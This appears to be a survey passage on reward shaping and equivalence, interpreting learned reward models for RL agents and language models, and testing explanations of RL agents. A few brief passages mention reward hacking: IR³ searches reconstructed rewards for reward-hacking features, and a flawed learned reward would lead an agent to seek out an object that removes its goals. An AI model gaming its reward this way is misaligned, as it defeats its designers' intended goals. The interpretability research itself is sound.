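The potentials after the first are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the episode never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. All actions in s lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The proof works however the environment responds to actions.

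In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 1.62 in the starting state, 1.8 after B's first step and 2 after its second:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| B, first step | 0 | 0.9 × 1.8 − 1.62 = 0 |
| B, second step | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0 |
| B, third step | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The returns are now −0.62 for A and 0 for B, so the gap is still 0.62. But one function gives a reward of 2 for finishing B, while the other gives no reward for B and penalizes the agent for taking A.

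Bonuses that do not have this form can change which policy is best. If an agent earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping away, its best policy may be to go back and forth. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Other changes are sure to preserve it only if the environment stays fixed. For example, replacing a guaranteed reward of 5 with an even chance of 0 or 10 keeps the average the same, but if the chance of 0 then rises to 90%, the average falls to 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such changes to work out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward function.

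Behaviour alone therefore cannot identify a single reward function. An observer who sees an agent always pick B, and assumes that only A and the end of B give a reward, can conclude that B's reward is at least 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times A's. If γ were 0.7, the minimum would be 2.04 times. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the behaviour, since every policy is then equally good.

Watching the agent in more than one task helps narrow down its reward function. If the agent switches from B to A when B's reward is halved, B's original reward must be between about 1.23 and 2.47 times A's.

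### Rewriting a reward so that people can read it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turn this ambiguity to advantage. They search the equivalent versions of a reward function for one that is easier to read, by adjusting the potentials to minimise a cost. One cost favours rewards that are mostly near zero:

J = average of |r′(s,a,s′)| over transitions

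Another penalises changes in reward from one step to the next, so that the reward varies smoothly. The method only requires evaluating the original reward, which can be any neural network.

Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid where the original reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward with potentials that were either random or based on the distance to the goal. The method recovered a reward close to the original in each case.

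The simplest version of a reward function is not always the most informative. In the two-action example, the absolute values of the rewards add up to 3 in the original and 0.62, the lowest possible total, in the shaped version. The search could therefore choose the shaped version, which hides the reward for B.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on demonstrations and on comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In the grid, the learned rewards still looked noisy after rewriting. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb a hill, rewriting made them simpler but left some noise. The same method cleaned up shaped versions of the true reward, so the remaining noise probably comes from errors in the learned rewards.

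Equivalence also means only that the two reward functions have the same best policy. Shaping can make that policy easier or harder to find, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the readable version.

### Inspecting a learned reward

Designers can check a reward model by training an agent on it and watching the agent, but if the agent does badly, either the reward or the training may be at fault. They can avoid some of this difficulty by learning the reward as a decision tree, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can hurt performance.

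Russell and Santos (2019) fitted a decision tree to an existing reward function. They compared the features that mattered across all states with those that mattered in individual states, and treated agreement between the two as a reason to trust the explanation. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, objected that the tree may not reproduce the original function's flaws, and examined the reward network directly.

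Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the true reward from an expert's play, which should be easier than learning from human judgements. In one grid, a goal block appeared in one of two corners, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. Computing this reward requires checking where the goal was before the move, but a gradient map showed that the network mostly used the screen after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise.

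They tested this with edited screens. With no goal block, the network output about 1. With two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it output about 0, and with many goal blocks it output a large negative number.

The reward network learned the wrong rule but still trained a good policy in a grid with two goals. It gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The rule would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would seek out that object.

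In Atari games, saliency maps showed that the reward network for Breakout followed the ball, while the one for Seaquest used the displayed score. Seaquest updates its score at once, so a change in those pixels reveals the reward. When Michaud and colleagues hid the score, the Seaquest network's output became much noisier and the Breakout network's did not change. They then trained PPO agents with and without the score on screen:

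| Game | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score in Seaquest reduced agents' return by 47% under the true reward but only 24% under the learned one. The saliency map correctly showed that the network's output would change, but not how much this would matter to an agent. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the output greatly but leaves the best policy the same, whereas swapping the rewards of the two best states can change which policy is best. Rewriting the reward before applying these methods, as Jenner and Gleave propose, would remove some of the irrelevant differences.

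### Inferring the reward behind someone's decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which observed behaviour makes sense. It is usually used to train an agent to match an expert, but the inferred reward can also serve as an explanation if people can understand it.

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, apply this to doctors. They assume that a doctor weighs what would happen to the patient under each treatment:

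R(h,a) = w₁ × E[tumour volume after a | h] + w₂ × E[side effects after a | h]

Here h is the patient's history. A doctor who wants to reduce both outcomes has negative weights, and one who treats aggressively has a larger weight on tumour volume. The method has only past records to work with, so it first trains a model to predict the outcomes of treatments the patient did not receive. This model has to correct for the fact that doctors choose treatments according to how the patient is doing. The method then repeats three steps:

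1. Find the best policy for the current weights, starting from random ones.
2. Estimate the outcomes that this policy would accumulate over time.
3. Move the weights in the direction that makes the doctors' accumulated outcomes look better than the policy's.

It stops when the two sets of outcomes nearly match.

In a simulation with true weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the method recovered the weights more reliably over ten runs than versions with simpler prediction models. Its policy matched the simulated doctor's choices 81.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a version that ignored the patient's history.

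Bica and colleagues then studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with medical guidelines. The policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, against 77.5% for the best alternative. But nobody knows the doctors' true weights, and other weights might match their decisions about as well.

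Limiting the reward to a few weighted outcomes removes much of the ambiguity, but the method assumes that the discount factor is known, that the weights stay constant over time, and that the records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome. Bica and colleagues say the weights describe how doctors effectively behave, not calculations that doctors perform.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the inferred reward readable by expressing it as code. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and an evolutionary search improves them using expert demonstrations. Agents trained on the resulting code did well compared with agents that imitated the expert or learned from the true reward. This shows that the code is a useful reward, though a different program could explain the same demonstrations.

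### Reward models for language models

Developers often tune language models with a reward model trained on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other answer, and σ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a single score means little and an explanation needs to compare answers to the same prompt.

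*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's preferences by rewriting the answers it compares. GPT-4o makes the higher-scoring answer worse, or the lower-scoring one better, on one of 15 attributes such as clarity or harmlessness. If the reward model's preference flips, that attribute mattered. The method found flips in both directions for 69% of comparisons in a harmlessness dataset, 80% in a helpfulness dataset and 33% in a dataset of long answers. Two simpler rewriting methods found them for at most 26% of comparisons in any dataset.

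Only one of the three reward models tested had been trained on the harmlessness data, and its scores changed most clearly when an answer became more harmful, which supports the method. The rewrites also revealed a flaw. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model gave a refusal the higher score, but that score rose further after GPT-4o made the refusal disrespectful.

A fixed list of attributes cannot reveal a preference for something not on the list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in its own words why one answer scored higher than another, with reasons such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". It tests each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The language model then trains on which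 of its reasons passed.

For one reward model, 48% of the explainer's reasons passed both tests after this training, up from 32% before it. GPT-4o's reasons passed 36% of the time. The attributes from Jiang and colleagues passed 21% of the time, although that method had to rely on three attributes chosen by GPT-4o.

Using 50 pairs of answers, the explainer helped to identify six suspicious preferences in another reward model, including preferences for padding and for repeating the user's details. He and colleagues added these features to worse answers and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations. The explanations made more difference on a second test, which measured bias.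 Accuracy there rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after retraining on ordinary data.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token, or unit of text, in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama. This method does not require researchers to choose attributes or rewrite answers.

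Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" highest and mostly slurs and words about violence lowest. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest and mostly fragments of computer code lowest. Both gave very low scores to some names for minority groups, possibly because these names appear often in the rejected answers in safety training data.

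Christian and colleagues also compared the models with a website where 12,515 people had ranked more than 7,000 things by choosing between pairs. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, whereas the models scored one-word answers. Those scores also show little about how a reward model scores a full reply.

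The difference between "love" and "freedom" came from the language models that the reward models were built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by training reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two. An explanation that mentions only the human preference data would miss this source.

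Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so that a few features produce each score. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in an existing reward model and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean up preference data. In *SparseRM* (2025), four of the ten most prominent features for preferences about truthfulness were labelled as concerning whether a statement was correct. The labels came from an online feature database, so they describe what tends to activate a feature, not how it affects the score.

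### Rewards inferred from trained language models

Some methods infer a reward from language models without examining a reward model at all. In theory, tuning a model π₁ on a reward r, with a penalty for moving too far from π₁, produces a model π₂ that satisfies

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) × exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the tuning and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

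r(x,y) = (1/β) log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues applies this to pairs of existing models. The raw ratio exaggerates tokens that neither model would use. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ gets a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gets only 0.69. Multiplying by the average of the two probabilities reverses the order, giving about 0.000000003 and 0.31.

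With this correction, "freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 comparisons of a Llama model with a Gemma model. Llama is not a tuned version of Gemma, however, so these scores describe a reward that would account for the difference between the models, but neither model trained on it.

The same ambiguity appears when a model has learned by imitating expert text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the log probability of each token is a shaped reward with no discounting:

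log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The potential is the state value, as in the two-action table, so the probabilities combine the reward for a token with the change in state value that the token causes.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models tuned on human feedback, treating their outputs as expert demonstrations, and reports that the reward it recovers is not unique. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward as a separate network and searches it for features linked to reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the designers wanted). Because several rewards can fit the same outputs, a suspicious feature in the reconstructed network may be absent from the reward the developers used. Changing that feature and retraining the language model would show whether the feature accounts for the unwanted behaviour.

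## Testing explanations of reinforcement learning agents

Explanations of reinforcement learning agents need separate tests for faithfulness (whether they describe the agent correctly) and usefulness (whether they help people). Exact Shapley values can leave a person unable to predict the agent's next move, and a fluent sentence can satisfy someone even if it has nothing to do with the agent's policy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers strongly prefer tests that do not involve people.

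### Deleting the features an explanation marks

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the agent's output changes. If the explanation is accurate, the output should change a lot, and removing the features marked as unimportant should change it little.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a benchmark on this idea with six trained agents. Four of them play games that a list of numbers describes: Cart Pole (4 numbers), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game (520). The other two play Breakout and Pong from pixels. The benchmark has five scores:

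| Score | What the test alters | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Sets the most important features to zero | How often the agent keeps its action | Low |
| AUM | Sets the least important features to zero | How often the agent keeps its action | High |
| PGI | Adds slight noise to the most important features | Change in the agent's output | High |
| PGU | Adds slight noise to the least important features | Change in the agent's output | Low |
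| RIS | Changes the whole input slightly | Change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input | Low |

Xiong and colleagues compared SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and five others. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internal computations. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's responses around one state. TabularSHAP, their own method, trains decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees. The last two work only on lists of numbers. These methods scored best:

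| Game | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | TabularLIME | TabularLIME | TabularSHAP |
| Lunar Lander | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | TabularLIME | TabularLIME | DeepSHAP |
| Cart Pole | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Flappy Bird | TabularSHAP | SARFA | Integrated gradients | TabularSHAP | DeepSHAP |
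| Breakout | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients |
| Pong | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | DeepSHAP |

Which method scores best depends on how the test alters the features. In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP was the best method when the test set features to zero. But when the test added noise, altering the features that TabularSHAP had marked as unimportant changed the output more (0.522) than altering the ones it had marked as important (0.452). Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, whose effects are hard to predict in a complex network. Setting features to zero is also a problem, because a pole angle of zero means that the pole is upright. The test therefore gives the agent a false reading instead of hiding the angle.

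In Pong, no method scored above 16.9% when the least important pixels were set to zero. Pong has six actions, so an agent choosing at random would match its original action about 17% of the time. The altered screens may be so unlike the game that the scores mostly reflect how the network reacts to strange images. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), which discusses explainable AI in general, makes the same objection to deletion scores, because they are calculated without checking whether the altered input resembles the training data.

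Two details of the benchmark also affect the rankings. First, for methods that can give features negative credit, Xiong and colleagues ranked the features by both signed and absolute credit and reported the better result. SARFA and the blur method give only positive scores, so they had only one ranking. Second, an explanation that never changed would get a perfect RIS, whatever the agent did.

Deletion tests mainly check the order in which an explanation ranks features. Infidelity, one of the criteria that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses, also checks the amounts:

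infidelity = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here x is the input, I is what the tester subtracts from it, s is the model's output and φ is the list of credits. If the credits imply that a change will lower the output by 0.3 but the output falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.04. The result depends on which changes the tester tries. Atrey and colleagues edited the game itself, which at least produces valid screens, though the agent may never encounter them in play.

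### Replaying an episode with the marked steps randomised

For methods that pick out decisive time steps, the usual test changes actions instead of features. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, took theirs from the earlier EDGE paper:

1. Choose the stretch of an episode that the explanation marks as most important, with a fixed length such as 10% of the steps.
2. Replay the episode up to the start of that stretch.
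3. Force the agent to act at random until the stretch ends.
4. Let the agent finish the episode, and measure how much the final reward changed.

*RICE* (2024) gives the score as

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the average change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the episode. If random actions in 10% of the steps cause half the largest possible change, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.61. If it takes 40% of the steps to cause the full change, the score is only 0.92. *RICE* also scores randomly chosen steps, which is a necessary control because acting at random can cost reward almost anywhere.

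StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games that Cheng and colleagues tried. They also tested the explanations by attacking the agent at the 10% of steps each method marked as most critical. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask, 63.0 with EDGE and 36.2 with a method that ranks steps by the gap between the best and average action values. In Connect 4, the win rate fell by 35.4 points with StateMask and 33.3 with EDGE, a difference within the variation between runs.

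These tests somewhat favour StateMask, because it trains its mask by forcing random actions, as the fidelity test does. Random actions can also take an agent to positions it would never reach in play. If it then loses, this may be because it cannot recover from an unfamiliar position, not because its original decisions were especially important. Cheng and colleagues add that StateMask can miss helpful and harmful steps that cancel each other out.

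### Planted flaws and exact answers

If testers build a flaw into an agent, they know what a good explanation should reveal. Examples include the Atari agents that read hints from the top of the screen and the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used driving agents whose behaviour changed after a trigger event, and participants had to identify the trigger. Eight people used ASQ-IT, a system that finds clips matching a user's description, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, so the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

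Planted flaws tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones. Hint pixels never appear in a normal game, and they indicate exactly what the agent should do. The Pong agent that relied on its opponent's paddle had a subtler flaw, because the paddle usually moves with the ball. A method that finds planted pixels may not find a shortcut like that. A flaw with a rare trigger can be too hard to find, because a summary of ordinary play cannot reveal it if the trigger never occurs there.

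In a small environment, researchers can compare an explanation with the exact answer, as Beechey and Şimşek did for Shapley values in Mastermind. Lu and colleagues scored how far the learned masks in their monster-and-treasure task were from the ideal ones, and counted a score below 1 as good. The method that received the true reward types averaged 0.507, and R-Mask averaged 1.913.

An exact answer can still measure the wrong quantity. Exact Shapley values under the marginal rule include the policy's responses to road signs that do not exist, so an approximation could match them perfectly without describing how the car behaves on its route. Errors averaged over all possible states have a similar weakness if the agent visits only a few of them.

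When exact answers are unavailable, a tester can check whether an explanation predicts the agent's behaviour. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do in edited states. The paper acknowledges that some edits may be invalid and that the language model may rely on its own assumptions. The test states also come from each explanation's claims, so the test may be easier for an explanation with a few simple claims.

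### What people can do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation actionable if it can change what people do. They propose measuring this through tasks with right answers, and for debugging they list five measures:

| Measure | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next move or moves | May be easy to guess, and shows little about long plans |
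| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Predicts what the agent will try to achieve next | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Picks a change to the state that would change the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | Answers one of the other questions against a hidden clock | Very noisy |

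One suggestion for testing explanations when people and agents work together is to measure the team's score, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long they take. The test in which people solved chess puzzles with SARFA's maps is an example of measuring the score.

Each task can also test only some explanations. An explanation that states the next action makes it pointless to ask people to predict that action, and a counterfactual explanation may contain the answer to the counterfactual question. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to show how much people can guess. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the group without explanations sometimes predicted best. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 33 of the 70 participants received no explanation and had to work out why an agent had failed.

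Many studies instead collect opinions. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves", and took their high ratings as a sign of strong trust. A prediction task would have shown whether they could anticipate the moves. Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which explanation of a football-like game best matched their intuition. StateMask won 71% of the votes for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one, and the researchers concluded that it helps people understand the agent. But a weak agent may act for reasons that do not match anyone's intuition.

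Tests should also check whether an explanation helps people trust the right agent, since an explanation that raises trust in a bad agent does harm. To measure this, Huber and colleagues had people choose which of two Ms. Pac-Man agents should play on their behalf.

Xiong and colleagues are wary of human tests, arguing that the results depend on the testers' skill and that people favour simple, persuasive explanations. This is a strong objection to ratings but a weaker one to prediction tasks, because a persuasive but wrong explanation should lead to wrong predictions. Gyevnar and Towers still see a use for ratings alongside tasks, because comparing the two can reveal people who are confident but wrong.

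Few papers test explanations with people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers in their 2022 survey, and Towers and colleagues report that a larger 2024 version found them in 16 of 74. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Its keyword search may have missed some studies, and it covered a far broader range of papers than the surveys did.

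### Four kinds of explanation on one task

User studies often compare a new method with a single baseline. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, participants each used the new method and an older one, and they answered questions better with the new one. Septon and colleagues combined two families of methods, summaries and reward bars. Towers and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation on the same task.

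Researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing lives as fast as possible. Each of 100 people answered four questions with each kind of explanation, picking the agent's goal from these four options. They then rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
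|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and plot of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sentence stating the next action gives none of the agent's reasons, so it serves as the kind of baseline Gyevnar and Towers recommend. People rated it almost as highly as the videos for understanding, but they were right about half as often with the sentence as with the videos.

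People's confidence was an equally poor indicator of whether their answers were correct. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers with SARFA maps, and got 24% of those right. With the videos, accuracy did rise with confidence, from 49% for neutral answers to 60% for very confident ones.

With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people expect to matter for a goal differ from those the network relies on. SARFA maps had helped chess players solve puzzles, but there the task was to find a good move rather than infer a goal, so a method's usefulness depends on the task.

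The videos clearly did best, but the reason is less clear. The study had no group that watched ordinary clips of the agent's play, so the benefit may come from seeing the agent move and not from how the method selects the clip. Even with videos, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that hunted ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. Towers and colleagues also note that some participants found the survey confusing, that four questions per method is few, and that the agents sometimes did badly at their own goals.

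### From small games to larger agents

Small games make testing easier because researchers can calculate exact answers, participants learn the rules quickly, and there are few actions to choose from. But methods that do well there may not do well elsewhere. EDGE was much further behind StateMask in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu than in simpler games, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. Conversely, in *XRL-Bench*, TabularLIME had the worst AIM in Cart Pole (0.613) but almost tied for the best in Dunk City Dynasty (0.215 against 0.214).

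Computation time also differs between environments. Every method took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation in Lunar Lander. In Dunk City Dynasty, TabularLIME and GradientSHAP took about 10 seconds, while TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds. Tests with people also become harder to design, because Dunk City Dynasty has 52 actions, and an agent that takes thousands of steps to reach its goal may have a plan that no single prediction would reveal.

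Gyevnar and Towers reply that toy environments are a necessary first step, but want the field to move on to shared benchmarks closer to real uses, perhaps with a public competition. Milani and colleagues propose two kinds of benchmark. One would compare explanations of the same type, such as decision trees, in environments simple enough to have a known correct explanation. The other would score how well any type of explanation helps people with a particular task. It would not need a known correct explanation, so it could work for larger agents.

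Xiong and colleagues used TabularSHAP to explain why computer-controlled players in the commercial fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint* attacked twice before using a special move that experts use straight after the first attack. According to TabularSHAP, the main reason was an input marking the move as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a software bug that failed to register the player as standing on the ground after an attack. Once they fixed it, the players learned the expert combination. The explanation helped find a real fault in a complex game, but this is one case that the developers chose to report, and they did not test how quickly engineers would have found the bug without the explanation.
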